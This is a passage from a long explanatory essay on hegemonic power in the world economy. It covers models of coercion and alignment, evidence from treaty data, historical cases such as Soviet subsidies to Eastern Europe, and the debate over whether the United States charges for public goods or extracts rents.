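| 0.75 to 1.5 | Everyone aligns or nobody does | Everyone joins | Yes |
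| Above 1.5 | Everyone aligns | Everyone joins | No |

A small hegemon that threatens others risks ending up with no trading partners, while a very large one gets what it wants without threats. Coercion therefore helps a hegemon of intermediate size, though the exact range depends on the numbers assumed. When countries' preferences differ more strongly, a threat may persuade only some of them to join, which leaves the world divided into lasting blocs.

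In the model, alignment without threats always raises total welfare, even though some countries lose. Alignment under threat may reduce total welfare, because countries very different from the hegemon may give up more than the others gain.

### When a second hegemon splits the world

Broner and colleagues then add a rising hegemon whose preferences are the opposite of the incumbent's. The rising hegemon weighs the same costs and benefits as the small country in the first table. The incumbent's size must be greater than k − ½, which is 1 in the illustration, for the rising hegemon to prefer a world in which everyone follows the incumbent.

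The rising hegemon also needs to be large enough to influence the others. If the incumbent's size is 0.8, a rival larger than 0.3 can split the world by announcing that it will keep its own policy, because the remaining countries then no longer gain enough from following the incumbent. If the incumbent's size is 1.2, a rival larger than 0.3 prefers to align, and by doing so early it ensures that everyone else does too.

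When the world splits into blocs, countries close to the rising hegemon gain, but total welfare falls. Broner and colleagues find that the incumbent and its closest allies lose most. The incumbent can delay the split with threats. While the rival is small, it follows the incumbent's rules, but eventually it can attract enough countries to do without the incumbent's bloc.

A rising power with similar preferences does not have this effect. Broner and colleagues suggest that this is why US growth did not harm the open economy of the Pax Britannica, and that China's rise may be different. The model takes each hegemon's size as given, so it leaves out the possibility that an incumbent restricts trade to slow its rival's growth.

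### Testing the theory on 77,000 treaties

Governments often commit to common rules by signing treaties, so Broner and colleagues use treaties to measure policy alignment. Their Global Treaty Database contains 76,849 agreements that sovereign states signed between 1800 and 2020. About 60% deal with economic matters, and the largest category is loans and finance.

Being a hegemon raised a country's share of the world's new treaties by about 5 to 8 percentage points, after accounting for population and exports. In the 1990s most countries signed more treaties with the United States than with China, but by the 2010s most signed more with China.

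Broner and colleagues use a gravity model, as Accominotti and Flandreau did for the nineteenth century, to test whether treaties are associated with trade. The table expresses their main results as the extra trade associated with doubling the number of treaties two countries have signed in the past 20 years.

| Comparison | Period | Extra trade |
|---|---|---|
| Between different pairs of countries | 1830–2020 | 19% |
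| Within the same pair over time | 1830–2020 | 7% |
| Within the same pair over time | 1830–1913 | 8% |
| Within the same pair over time | 1946–2020 | 7% |
| Within the same pair, allowing for tariffs and trade agreements | 1988–2020 | 4% |

The 19% figure is probably too high an estimate of the effect of treaties, because countries with long-standing ties tend both to sign more treaties and to trade more. Comparing the same pair of countries at different times removes these lasting differences.

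Broner and colleagues also calculate that a country going from 26 to 47 recent treaties with the United States would trade about 21% more with it. They multiply their estimate by the percentage increase in treaties, which exaggerates the effect of such a large change. The correct figure from the same estimate is about 16%, and the comparison within pairs gives about 6%.

Trade tends to be higher after countries sign treaties but not reliably higher in the decade before, which is some evidence that treaties do not merely follow trade. Broner and colleagues still warn against reading the results as causal, and governments may sign treaties when they expect trade to grow. Two countries that both sign an unusually large share of their treaties with the United States also trade about 5% more with each other, as the theory predicts.

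A count of treaties is a crude measure. It gives a minor loan agreement the same weight as a customs union, and it does not record whose policy changed or whether a country signed willingly. The treaty that Britain forced on China in 1842 would count as much as the Cobden-Chevalier treaty. In the 1950s most of Eastern Europe signed more treaties with the Soviet Union than with the United States, but this is not good evidence that a large market attracted them. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that common rules accompany trade than that hegemons can spread those rules without threats.

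The number of new treaties has fallen steeply since 2001. Broner and colleagues take this as a sign that power is more evenly spread and countries are less aligned. But countries may also have signed fewer because by then they already had most of the treaties they wanted.

### How a hegemon joins its threats

The hegemon in this theory wants other countries only to adopt its policy. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) considers a hegemon that also wants money and political concessions. In their framework, its power comes from its ability to combine threats across many relationships, so that a foreign government or firm that defies it in one loses all of them.

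One of their examples is China's Belt and Road Initiative, which combines loans to developing countries with trade. Suppose a government would gain 50 by defaulting on a Chinese loan but lose access to future loans worth 40. It would default, so China would not lend. If China also threatened to cut off trade worth another 30 to the government, default would lose it 70, so it would repay and China could lend. China could then demand concessions that cost the borrower up to 20, and the borrower would still gain from the loan.

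A threat of this sort creates value before the hegemon takes a share, whereas a threat to withdraw something the target already relies on only takes value. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), deals with the second kind of threat. If a foreign bank earns 100 with access to the American payment system and 70 without it, the United States can demand anything that costs the bank less than 30. The 70 is the bank's outside option, and a hegemon that uses its full power will leave the bank with no more than that.

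The United States has demanded that European banks stop financing trade between Iran and other countries, although the trade was legal where the banks were based. Each bank considers its own losses and ignores the effect on its country's economy, so a hegemon can sometimes get more from firms than from their government. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* that a government can be the better target when it controls firms over which the hegemon has little direct power.

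### Why the last tenth of a market matters most

The damage a hegemon can do depends on how much of an input it supplies and how easily buyers can switch to other suppliers. Economists measure how easily buyers can switch by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 3 means that when one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, buyers cut their purchases from the first supplier by about 3% relative to the second.

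If the hegemon supplies a share s of an input and the elasticity is e, losing that supply multiplies the input's cost by (1 − s) to the power −1/(e − 1). The table shows the result for an elasticity of 3, chosen only for illustration.

| Hegemon's share of the input | Cost of the input after a cut-off, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 85% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 4.5 |
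| 99% | 10 |

The hegemon's power therefore rises steeply as it approaches control of the whole supply. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, use this to criticise American officials who are reassured by China's small share of global finance. A Chinese payment system that grew from 1% to 10% of the market would still be minor commercially, but in the table, losing American services would then raise costs to about three times their original level instead of ten.

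One way to estimate power is to use data on what each country buys and from whom. By this measure, finance is an important source of American power, since the United States and its allies supply more than 80 or 90% of financial services in many countries. China's power comes almost entirely from manufacturing. Most industries give neither country much power, because its share of supply is too small or buyers can find good substitutes.

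The American shares include those of its coalition partners, so the United States would have less power if its allies refused to take part. The estimates also depend on the elasticity of substitution, which is hard to estimate for a payment system that few countries have had to replace. They apply to a period long enough for firms to change suppliers but too short for a country to build a new financial system.

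### How other countries defend themselves

A country that expects coercion can prepare alternatives. After Western countries imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the much broader financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

Such preparations can harm everyone else. A payment system is more useful when more banks belong to it, so each country that leaves makes it less attractive to those that remain, and some of them may leave too. In the simplest model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, the hegemon takes everything that a country gains by using its system, so every country bans the system and relies on its own. They all end up worse off than if there had been no hegemon to defend against.

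This result is extreme because the hegemon leaves its partners none of the gain. If it could commit to taking only a modest share, it would keep more countries in its system and collect more in the end, and the countries would also be better off. Because the hegemon has most of its power only when its control is nearly complete, countries may also become much safer by slightly diversifying just a few inputs.

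A hegemon can make its partners more dependent by selling to them at low prices. Cheap exports discourage other countries from developing their own industries, which makes a later threat to cut off supplies more effective. Until then, foreign customers benefit from the low prices. Clayton and colleagues suggest that gaining this power may be a reason for China to subsidise its manufactured exports. Such a subsidy is the reverse of the optimal tariff, which a large country uses to raise the price of its exports relative to its imports.

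### Two hegemons and the countries between them

*The Great Game*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), adds competition between the United States and China for influence over countries that buy from both. A country that one hegemon cuts off can still buy from the other.

Suppose a country earns 100 by using both American and Chinese technology, 95 with American technology alone and 90 with Chinese technology alone. Losing American technology would cost it 10 and losing Chinese technology would cost it 5, so the United States can demand 10 and China 5, which leaves the country with 85. If the United States were the only supplier and the country could earn nothing without American technology, it might have to hand over everything it earned.

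A second hegemon helps a country much less if the two hegemons sell unrelated things. Suppose American finance is worth 60 to the country and Chinese machinery is worth 40, and neither can replace the other. Each hegemon can then take the full value of what it supplies.

The hegemons also trade with each other, so each can choose to contain or accommodate the other. If the United States stops selling advanced chips to China, Chinese technology becomes less useful. In the example, the value of Chinese technology alone might fall from 90 to 80, and the value of both countries' technology together from 100 to 98. The United States could then demand 18 (98 minus 80) instead of 10. It would gain from containment if its chip makers lost less than 8 in profits.

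Clayton and colleagues find that containment is more likely when the hegemons' products are close substitutes, because the rival's products then give third countries better outside options. When the products serve different purposes, each hegemon would rather sell to the other and extract rents from third countries.

Countries caught between hegemons can be worse off when the hegemons are friendly than when they are rivals. Rivals' opposing demands partly cancel out, and each rival may improve what it offers. When hegemons accommodate each other, their demands may add up instead.

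Broner and colleagues take a much less favourable view of a second hegemon. They find that the split it causes can reduce trade and total welfare. A small country may therefore get a larger share of a smaller gain. Whether it is better off depends on how much trade it loses and how badly a single hegemon would have treated it.

### Why very large hegemons need not threaten but could

In one theory very large hegemons don't need threats, while in the other a hegemon's threats are most powerful when it has a near-monopoly. These results are compatible because the hegemons in the two theories want different things.

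*Hegemonic Globalization* assumes that the hegemon benefits when other countries adopt its policy and cannot ask them for anything else. Once the hegemon is large enough, they adopt the policy for their own reasons, so a threat adds nothing. But a large market alone does not lead other countries to hand over money or political concessions, so a hegemon that wants those needs an explicit or implicit threat.

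Suppose the hegemon in the first illustration grows until it is twice as large as all the small countries combined. Full trade with the whole world is now worth 24 to the country opposite it. Changing its policy loses that country 6, leaving it with 18, compared with 14 if nobody had aligned. It aligns willingly, without any threat from the hegemon. But if the hegemon and its partners cut it off, it would have nothing. A hegemon that wanted money could therefore demand almost 18, and any charge above 4 would leave the country worse off than if nobody had aligned.

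Broner and colleagues measure a hegemon's strength by the size of its whole economy, while Clayton and colleagues measure it by the hegemon's share of particular inputs that buyers cannot easily replace. Having a huge economy does not guarantee control of such an input, and a much smaller state may have it, as Iran does at the Strait of Hormuz.

Other states may therefore be doing badly even if the hegemon never threatens them. The country in the first table, for example, lost by adopting the hegemon's policy although nobody had forced it to. In other cases, a threat may be so effective that the hegemon never has to carry it out or even voice it. Clayton and colleagues use language models to look for some of these hidden threats in company earnings calls and analysts' reports, where people discuss measures that governments have threatened but not taken. In these records, Western firms largely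 reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. The method will miss threats that nobody mentions to investors.

Visible threats are also a poor guide to whether a hegemon is extracting rents. A hegemon may threaten often because it is too weak to attract others, and a threat that makes lenders willing to lend can benefit the borrower. A better test compares what states have under the hegemon with what they would have without it, and with what they would have if they refused its terms.

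### Can a superpower use its power for good?

Frieden (2026), in *Comment*, a response to the work of Clayton and colleagues, argues that a very large country may take the lead in providing public goods, for the reason Olson gave. It can also move the world to an arrangement that makes every country better off, choosing the one that suits it best. Frieden thinks the United States did roughly this after 1945.

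In the simplest model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, the hegemon encourages banks to use its payment system exactly as much as a planner who cared about the whole world would, provided other governments have not restricted the system. It does so because each new user makes the system more valuable to the others, and it expects to collect that gain. Olson's stationary bandit improves the land he taxes for the same reason. But the hegemon also holds back other countries' own payment systems, which the planner would support, to keep the alternatives to its system poor.

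A hegemon can often choose among several possible outcomes, and Frieden sees no guarantee that it will choose one that helps others. His example is Nazi Germany, which used trade to make central Europe serve its war machine. The economist Albert Hirschman described that policy in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which prompted much of the present research. Germany's neighbours also got some benefit from the trade, but they depended on it far more than Germany depended on any of them.

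Frieden thinks the choice depends heavily on politics inside the hegemon, because different groups define the national interest differently. He also warns that observers cannot simply infer a government's goals from its conduct, since it acts with other governments' reactions in mind. A state that plans to extract rents from its partners later has good reason to be generous while they become dependent.

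## What restrains a leading power that could take more?

A hegemon's size and its partners' outside options limit how much it can take, but hegemons have often taken less than they could. The usual explanations are political. The hegemon may need allies against an enemy, may have accepted rules that limit it, may face pressure from its own citizens, or may expect to need goodwill later. The evidence for these explanations relies heavily on the United States after 1945, when most of these conditions held at once.

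### A common enemy

In the security version of the theory, trade can help a rival arm. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield argued in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993) that it can also help an ally arm, so governments care whom their firms trade with.

Suppose the hegemon gains 10 from free trade with a smaller country, and its partner gains 20. With a tariff, the hegemon would gain 12 and the partner 10. The partner spends a tenth of its gain on arms. Each unit of arms adds 3 to the hegemon's gain if the partner is an ally and subtracts 3 if the partner is an enemy.

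| Partner | Hegemon's gain under free trade | Hegemon's gain with a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 16 | 15 |
| Neutral | 10 | 12 |
| Enemy | 4 | 9 |

The hegemon would impose a tariff on any other country, but not on its ally. In this example, free trade with the ally is the better policy only if the chance that the ally will change sides is less than one in six. Gowa and Mansfield expected alliances to increase trade most in a bipolar world, one with two great powers, because they thought allies were less likely to change sides there. In data covering eighty years from 1905, they found that allies traded substantially more with each other, and that the difference was larger in bipolar periods.

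James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Tressa Tabares later tested the idea on trade between the major powers from 1907 to 1990. According to *Contrasting Theories*, a summary of their study, pairs of democracies traded more, and so did countries with similar political interests, but alliances did not have the expected effect. There have been few major powers, so such results can change with the choice of years and controls. Countries also tend to ally because their interests are similar, which makes the effects of alliances and interests hard to separate.

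Even a firm link between alliances and trade would not show that hegemons treat allies well, because a country can trade heavily on bad terms. Better evidence is that the United States accepted that Western Europe and Japan would keep some of their trade barriers. Webb and Krasner recall Krasner's explanation that the United States wanted to keep both within its sphere of influence.

Tierney (2021), in *Why Global Order Needs Disorder*, reverses hegemonic stability theory by arguing that a powerful state builds and sustains a liberal order because others contest its position. A hegemon without challengers would therefore have less reason to do so. This fits the contrast between American reluctance in the early 1930s and American aid in the late 1940s. It fits the 1990s badly, because the United States helped to found the WTO and bring new members into NATO after the Soviet Union had collapsed.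 Cold War habits could explain this, but then Tierney's argument, like Krasner's, has to assume that policy changes only after a delay.

An enemy can also lead a hegemon to demand more from its allies, because wars and arms races cost money. In 425 BC, six years into its war with Sparta, Athens more than doubled the tribute it assessed on its allies, who could not easily leave. A state that could join the other side can bargain for better terms, but the hegemon will hesitate to strengthen it because it might defect. The best-placed ally is probably one that is unlikely to defect but whose wealth and willing help the hegemon badly needs, such as Britain or West Germany in the 1950s.

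### Rules that a victor accepts for itself

Ikenberry (2000) argues in *After Victory* that a state that has just won a major war can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. A lasting order needs the consent of the weaker states, which fear both domination and abandonment. To win their consent, the victor joins institutions that limit how it may use its power. In return, the weaker states commit to rules that suit the victor and may still suit it after its lead has shrunk.

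Ikenberry compares this restraint to constitutions, which "limit the returns to power". A party that loses an election can accept the result because the constitution bars the winner from using office to destroy the loser. Other states can likewise accept a hegemon's advantage if the hegemon cannot turn every gain into a permanent one.

Ikenberry expects more of this institution-building when the victor's lead is large, because a stronger victor has more restraint to offer and weaker states have more to fear without it. He also expects democracies to make more credible promises, because their debates are public, foreign governments can lobby several branches of government, and a single ruler cannot reverse policy on a whim. He contrasts them with the Russian tsar Alexander, whose personal and eccentric foreign policy was one reason the powers failed to agree on a general security guarantee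 in 1815. Most of the Western victors in 1919 were democracies, and Ikenberry blames the failure of that year's settlement mainly on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and poor use of American power. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the founding of the Bretton Woods institutions, the United Nations and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan.

Ikenberry argues that the rules protected weaker states from domination and abandonment before American power declined. This gave them a reason to accept the rules early, even though they might have done better to wait for that decline and then bargain.

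Three settlements are not much evidence, and Ikenberry concedes that the Cold War makes the institutions' effect hard to judge, since it gave their members another reason to cooperate. He therefore relies on the years after 1989, when the Soviet threat had gone and American power was greater than ever, but Western Europe and Japan did not form a coalition against the United States. Other scholars have explained this without appealing to binding rules. The United States may have been too strong to oppose, or it may have bought its allies' cooperation.

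Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but rejected its main idea. "Institutions," he wrote, "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states." He argued that an institution controlled by a strong state can bind only the weak, while one outside that state's control has no means of holding it to the rules. He thought the allies stayed because they had little reason to fear American intentions.

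Schweller defended this view in Jervis, Nau and Schweller's *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters published in 2002. He pointed out that since the Cold War the supposedly bound hegemon had enlarged NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and two Balkan wars. Henry Nau replied in the same exchange that Ikenberry himself traces strong institutions to the gap in power and the presence of democracies, so the institutions may be a result of restraint more than its cause. Nau's objection is also a problem for Schweller's view, since trust in American intentions is not the same as power.

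Robert Jervis agreed with Schweller that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. But Jervis thought institutions could change what those leaders wanted and were able to do years earlier. NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status, which is largely why Germany has no nuclear weapons. On this view, the effect of institutions shows up in the options that governments never seriously consider.

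That is hard to disprove, so Schweller proposed a test. If institutions shape what states want, members should break the rules less often over time, even as the hegemon declines. More frequent violations would mean that the hegemon's power had kept members compliant. The test is good, but it requires a hegemon that is clearly in decline, and scholars have disagreed for fifty years about whether the United States is declining.

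Withdrawals give more direct evidence. A member can leave NATO with a year's notice and the WTO with six months', so no treaty can stop a determined hegemon from leaving. The American order of January 2026 to leave 66 organisations supports Schweller to that extent. But a government has little reason to leave rules that don't burden it, so some withdrawals suggest that the rules had been a constraint, or at least an expense. It also matters what the hegemon gives up, since it loses almost nothing by leaving an organisation whose benefits it would receive anyway, but may lose bases by leaving an alliance.

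Domestic law can make leaving an international institution harder. In 2023 Congress barred the president from taking the United States out of NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. But a president can still weaken an alliance from inside by removing troops or casting doubt on the promise to fight. Similarly, the United States disabled the WTO's appeals body while remaining a member.

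Restraint among members of an order may not extend to states outside it. Glaser (2019) criticises the concept of a "liberal international order" as inward-looking because it deals with relations among members and neglects their relations with other states. In *Reflections on After Victory*, Ikenberry (2019) considers how his original argument stands up to the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the order. He originally argued that a democracy's open politics reassured allies, but open politics also allow voters to choose a government that rejects its predecessors' commitments.

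### Exporters, protected industries and voters

Some of a hegemon's own firms gain from restraint. Suppose a steel tariff is worth $200 million a year to steelmakers and costs a hundred million households $3 each. Few people will write to a legislator about $3, so the steelmakers will probably win even though the country as a whole is worse off. They may lose if other countries threaten to retaliate against aircraft and grain, because exporters of those goods would have a large enough sum at stake to lobby against the tariff.

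Before 1934, Congress set each American tariff with domestic industries in mind, so exporters had little reason to lobby for lower ones. A law passed that year let the president cut tariffs by up to half in exchange for cuts abroad, without asking Congress to vote on each agreement. Exporters now had a reason to support a lower American tariff, because it could win them a specific tariff cut abroad. GATT extended such bargains to many countries at once. Jervis argues that as GATT increased trade, more firms came to depend on foreign customers, which increased domestic support for trade and prepared the way for the stronger WTO.

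The United States passed the Smoot-Hawley tariff in 1930 but led multilateral tariff cuts from 1947, which is fairly good evidence that domestic coalitions matter. The main objection is that the Second World War had ruined most of America's competitors, so its manufacturers had little to fear from imports in 1947. Textile and steel manufacturers asked for protection again once Europe and Japan had recovered.

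The United States was a democracy throughout, so regime type cannot explain the change. Schweller argues more generally that a liberal democracy can be isolationist or active abroad, and protectionist or in favour of free trade.

Democracy restrains extraction at home. Lanoszka notes that democratic rulers must bargain with a wide coalition, while autocrats can take heavily from groups with little bargaining power and reward core supporters with the proceeds. But foreigners cannot vote in the hegemon's elections. A democratic assembly initially condemned Mytilene to a massacre, and Lancashire's voters helped decide India's tariff. Voters may even favor a tariff that foreign sellers partly pay. Democracy therefore protects foreigners mainly when some voters share their interests, as exporters do, or care about them for other reasons, as Britain's abolitionists did.

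### How long the hegemon expects to lead

In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin argued that leadership becomes more expensive over time. Rivals copy the hegemon's technology and military methods, so it must spend more to stay ahead. Its allies leave it much of the cost of defence, and its own citizens grow used to consuming more and investing less. A government in this position can cut its commitments. It can also try to raise more money by taxing its citizens, demanding tribute or turning the terms of trade in its favour.

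In Olson's model, a bandit takes more when he expects to lose his territory. In Ikenberry's account, by contrast, a state that has won a major war restrains itself because it expects its power to decline and wants rules that will still benefit it afterwards.

An example shows when each of them is right. A hegemon can take 70 a year from its partners while it leads, or accept 40 and build common rules. After its lead ends, it will get 30 a year if it was restrained and the rules survive, and 10 otherwise. The table shows how long the rules must outlast its lead for the hegemon to gain from restraint, without discounting later gains.

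| Years of leadership left | Income given up by restraint | Years needed if the rules will survive | Years needed if they have an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 300 | 15 | 30 |
| 20 | 600 | 30 | 60 |

A hegemon near the end of its lead gives up less by restraining itself and benefits from the rules sooner. But if it expects the rules to end with its power, as Schweller's argument implies, it should take 70 while it can. A hegemon that expects to lead forever doesn't need rules to protect it later, though it may want them for other reasons.

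There is little historical evidence. Richard Nixon put a 10% surcharge on imports in August 1971, when dollars were leaving the country and American leadership had become more expensive. He removed it in December after other countries agreed to revalue their currencies. That looks like Gilpin's hegemon improving its terms. Britain gave up free trade in 1932, after it had lost its lead. But both governments were also dealing with an immediate crisis, and we seldom know how long a government expected its country to keep its lead. Elected leaders may not think that far ahead.

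### The Soviet Union in Eastern Europe

The Soviet Union changed how it treated Eastern European countries while many of these conditions stayed the same. After 1945 it removed factories from East Germany, collected reparations from Hungary and Romania, and bought Polish coal far below the world price. The economist Paul Marer estimated the net transfer from Eastern Europe to the Soviet Union at about $14 billion in the first decade after the war.

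Thirty years later, resources may have been flowing the other way. The Soviet Union mainly sold its allies fuel and raw materials in exchange for manufactured goods. From 1975, prices within the bloc followed the average world price of the previous five years, so the 1980 oil price was based on prices from 1975 to 1979. In *Soviet Subsidies to Eastern Economies*, Vanous and Marrese (1982) calculated that Poland paid 52% less for Soviet crude oil in 1980 than for oil from the West, and sold fishing trawlers to the Soviet Union for 149% more than Western buyers paid. Vanous and Marrese estimated that the total subsidy to Eastern Europe averaged $5.8 billion a year between 1974 and 1978.

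The estimated subsidy depends on the quality of East European machinery. Suppose the Soviet Union exchanges oil that would fetch $250 million in the West for Polish machines of the same official value. If the machines are worth $150 million, the subsidy is $100 million. If they are unreliable and worth only $100 million, the subsidy is $150 million. Crane (1988), in *Soviet Economic Policy Towards Eastern Europe*, thinks Marrese and Vanous valued the machinery too low. He treats their figures as an upper bound, including a total of $110 billion (in 1984 dollars) for 1970 to 1984.

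Scholars also disagree about Moscow's motive. Vanous and Marrese thought it was paying for military bases, a buffer against the West and political support, which it would otherwise have had to secure with more troops. But Crane finds it odd that Soviet payments to Poland did not rise faster than payments to calmer countries during the unrest of 1980 and 1981. Neither Moscow nor its allies knew how large the subsidy was, which would make it an unlikely form of payment for these benefits.

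Brada (1988), in *Interpreting the Soviet Subsidization of Eastern Europe*, argues that any preferential trading bloc produces winners and losers of this kind. A bloc short of capital and rich in energy will have expensive machines and cheap oil, whatever its politics. He calculates that Denmark received an implicit subsidy of $249 per person from other members of the European Community, which can be explained without allegiance. Crane's own statistical test supports Brada on which countries gained most, but it does not explain why Moscow tolerated the arrangement when oil became so valuable.

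Crane argues that Moscow held back because it feared unrest. Economic grievances had set off strikes in East Germany in 1953 and crises in Poland in 1956, 1970, 1976 and 1980, and a sudden rise in energy prices might have set off more. Earlier events support him. Moscow announced the end of East German reparations two months after the 1953 uprising, and after the 1956 crisis it cancelled Poland's debts to compensate for the cheap coal Poland had supplied.

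By the mid-1980s Eastern Europe had to send the Soviet Union almost 50% more goods than in 1975 for the same quantity of imports. CIA analysts concluded that Moscow had used the oil price to draw a growing flow of resources from the region without pressing its full advantage. It let its allies run trade deficits and kept accepting shoddy goods. Soviet officials also tried to reduce the subsidy but met stubborn resistance from the satellites' negotiators, so part of it may have remained because Moscow was unable to collect more.

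Rivalry with the United States cannot explain why Moscow went from stripping factories to selling cheap oil, because it was intense in both periods. Domestic voters cannot explain it either. Institutions restrained Moscow a little. In 1975 it broke a pricing agreement to charge more for oil, but it then accepted a formula that still delayed the increase. The bloc's treaties did not stop it from invading Hungary or Czechoslovakia. When the Soviet leadership discussed Poland in 1981, the party ideologist Mikhail Suslov argued against sending troops because the Soviet Union had done so much work for peace. Jervis takes this as a sign that past commitments can influence even such a government.

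The idea that a power takes less when it expects to stay longer fits parts of the record. Until 1949 nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would keep its zone of Germany, so it had reason to take machines it might not be able to tax later. Once its control was secure, it had to deal with the poverty and anger in its satellites. It also needed the goods less as it recovered from a war that had killed about 27 million of its people.

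None of this made the satellites free, or necessarily better off. Vanous and Marrese thought an independent Eastern Europe would probably have been much more productive, even without the subsidy. But the satellites had come to depend on Soviet trade and subsidies. According to *Making Sense of the Soviet Trade Shock in Eastern Europe*, losing them accounted for all of Hungary's fall in output after the Soviet trade system broke down, about 60% of Czechoslovakia's, and a quarter to a third of Poland's.

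The United States gave Western Europe about as much as the Soviet Union took from Eastern Europe. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* puts American aid at roughly $13.3 billion for 16 countries, and Washington required the Europeans to agree on their own plan first. Both superpowers faced the same rivalry, but the United States had emerged from the war richer, and it wanted customers and willing allies whose governments had to win elections. The aid may have mattered less to recovery than its reputation suggests. The St. Louis Fed's *Marshall Plan May Not Have Been Key to Europe's Reconstruction* finds no net flow of capital into Europe in these years and concludes that Europe largely rebuilt itself.

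### The conditions compared

| Condition | Predicted effect | Strength of evidence | How an observer could tell that it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous rival | The hegemon enriches allies whose strength it needs | Moderate; it fits American policy in the late 1940s, but not Athens or the early Soviet bloc | Aid and trade concessions rise with the threat and go to the most useful allies |
| Binding institutions | The hegemon accepts limits in return for consent | Weak to moderate; the Cold War obscures the main case | It obeys rulings that cost it something, and would lose valuable benefits by leaving |
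| Strong exporters | The hegemon keeps its market open to avoid retaliation | Fairly strong for tariffs, weak for other kinds of extraction | Protected industries lose political fights when exporters oppose them |
| Democratic government | Promises are more credible, but foreigners gain only if some voters share their interests | Weak | Allies can lobby, and a new leader needs the legislature's consent to break commitments |
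| Long time horizon | The hegemon gives up income now to keep partners or lasting rules | Strong in theory, thin in history | It pays for benefits that will arrive after its present leaders have left office |
| Costly resistance | The hegemon takes less when unrest would be expensive to suppress | Moderate; concessions followed unrest in the Soviet bloc | Demands fall after strikes or revolts, even if the hegemon could still enforce them |
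| Good outside options | Partners can refuse demands above a certain level | Fairly strong; the models and the British cases agree | Partners have refused or left without great harm |

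## Is the United States charging for public goods or extracting rents?

Scholars were arguing over who gained most from the American order long before Donald Trump put tariffs on most of the world. The United States' outsized share of NATO spending in the 1960s suggests that it overpaid for defence, but the political scientists Michael Mastanduno and Carla Norrlof think it benefited on balance in money and trade.

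### What leadership has earned and cost

In a 2009 article, Mastanduno called the United States both a "system maker" and a "privilege taker". It set up the postwar economic order and then used its position to import more than it exported for decades, while other countries accumulated dollars. West Germany and Japan accepted this because they relied on American troops and customers. China later held even more dollars but had never needed American protection, so Mastanduno expected the privilege to become less secure.

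Norrlof's *America's Global Advantage* (2010) argues that the United States gets a disproportionate share of the gains because its market, its currency and its armed forces support one another. For example, investors trust the dollar partly because of American military strength, and their trust makes it cheaper for the United States to borrow for its military.

The dollar's role has costs too. In 2009 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that the United States gained about $10 billion a year by issuing currency that foreigners hold and $90 billion from cheaper borrowing. It lost $30 to $60 billion because a stronger dollar hurt exporters and firms that compete with imports. The net gain was $40 to $70 billion, at most half a percent of national income. The sums are larger now. Foreigners hold about $1 trillion in dollar notes, which saves the United States $40 billion a year when interest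 rates are 4%.

Some people can lose a lot even when the country as a whole gains a little. The Treasury and home buyers benefit from cheap credit, while factory workers bear most of the losses from a strong dollar.

The economists Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Hélène Rey compare the United States, as issuer of the dollar, to an insurer. In ordinary years Americans earn more on their foreign assets than foreigners earn on American ones, and this difference is the premium. In a crisis, the shares and other risky assets that Americans own abroad lose value, while the Treasury bonds that foreigners own hold theirs. In the 2008 crisis, this shifted wealth worth more than a tenth of annual American output to the rest of the world. On this view, part of the dollar's privilege is payment for a service rather than rent.

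### The administration's case

*CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks* (Miran, 2025) makes the fullest official case for charging other countries. Stephen Miran, then chairman of Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, said the United States provides two global public goods: a security umbrella, and the dollars and Treasury bonds that other countries use for trade and savings. For example, China and Brazil can settle their trade with each other in dollars because neither trusts the other's currency enough.

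Miran argued that foreign demand keeps the dollar too strong for American trade to balance, and that this has helped to shrink the manufacturing workforce by more than a third since its peak. Without factories, he said, the United States would eventually be unable to supply either good. He wanted it to go on supplying both, with other countries paying in one or more of these ways:

- accepting American tariffs without retaliating
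- opening their markets and buying more American goods
- spending more on defence and buying more American weapons
- building factories in the United States
- writing cheques to the Treasury

In Kindleberger and Olson's terms, this is burden sharing, and a good deal of evidence supports it on defence. The argument about the dollar is weaker. Miran granted that foreign demand has kept American borrowing rates low, but he did not weigh that gain against the cost. Manufacturing jobs also shrank in Japan, which ran trade surpluses for most of the period. Timothy Taylor, on his blog Conversable Economist (2025), was surprised that officials call the dollar's role a burden, since Trump has threatened a 100% tariff on countries that abandon the dollar. If the role lost the United States money, its government would welcome other countries using the dollar less.

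The proposed payments also depend little on what each country receives. A tariff charges countries according to how much they sell to Americans. China sells a great deal, so it would pay heavily toward a security umbrella directed mainly against it. Miran expected the revenue to fund tax cuts and deficit reduction. Money is fungible, so this does not rule out a user fee, but nothing in the plan limits the charge to the cost of the service.

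In a late 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, the analyst Oren Cass makes a different argument, for what he calls reciprocity. He wrote that the United States should expect its allies to take the main responsibility for their own defence, keep their trade with it roughly balanced, and keep China out of the shared market. A country that refused would lose access to that market. This resembles the repeated game, in which each country stays open as long as the other does, and the allies could gain from it. American policy has not followed that rule closely. Brazil, Australia and Britain all bought more goods from the United States than they sold to it in 2024, yet Trump put tariffs on all three.

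### Who pays the tariffs

Tariffs make foreigners pay only if foreign sellers cut their prices. Miran expected them to, because countries with large surpluses have nowhere else to sell so much, while Americans can buy elsewhere.

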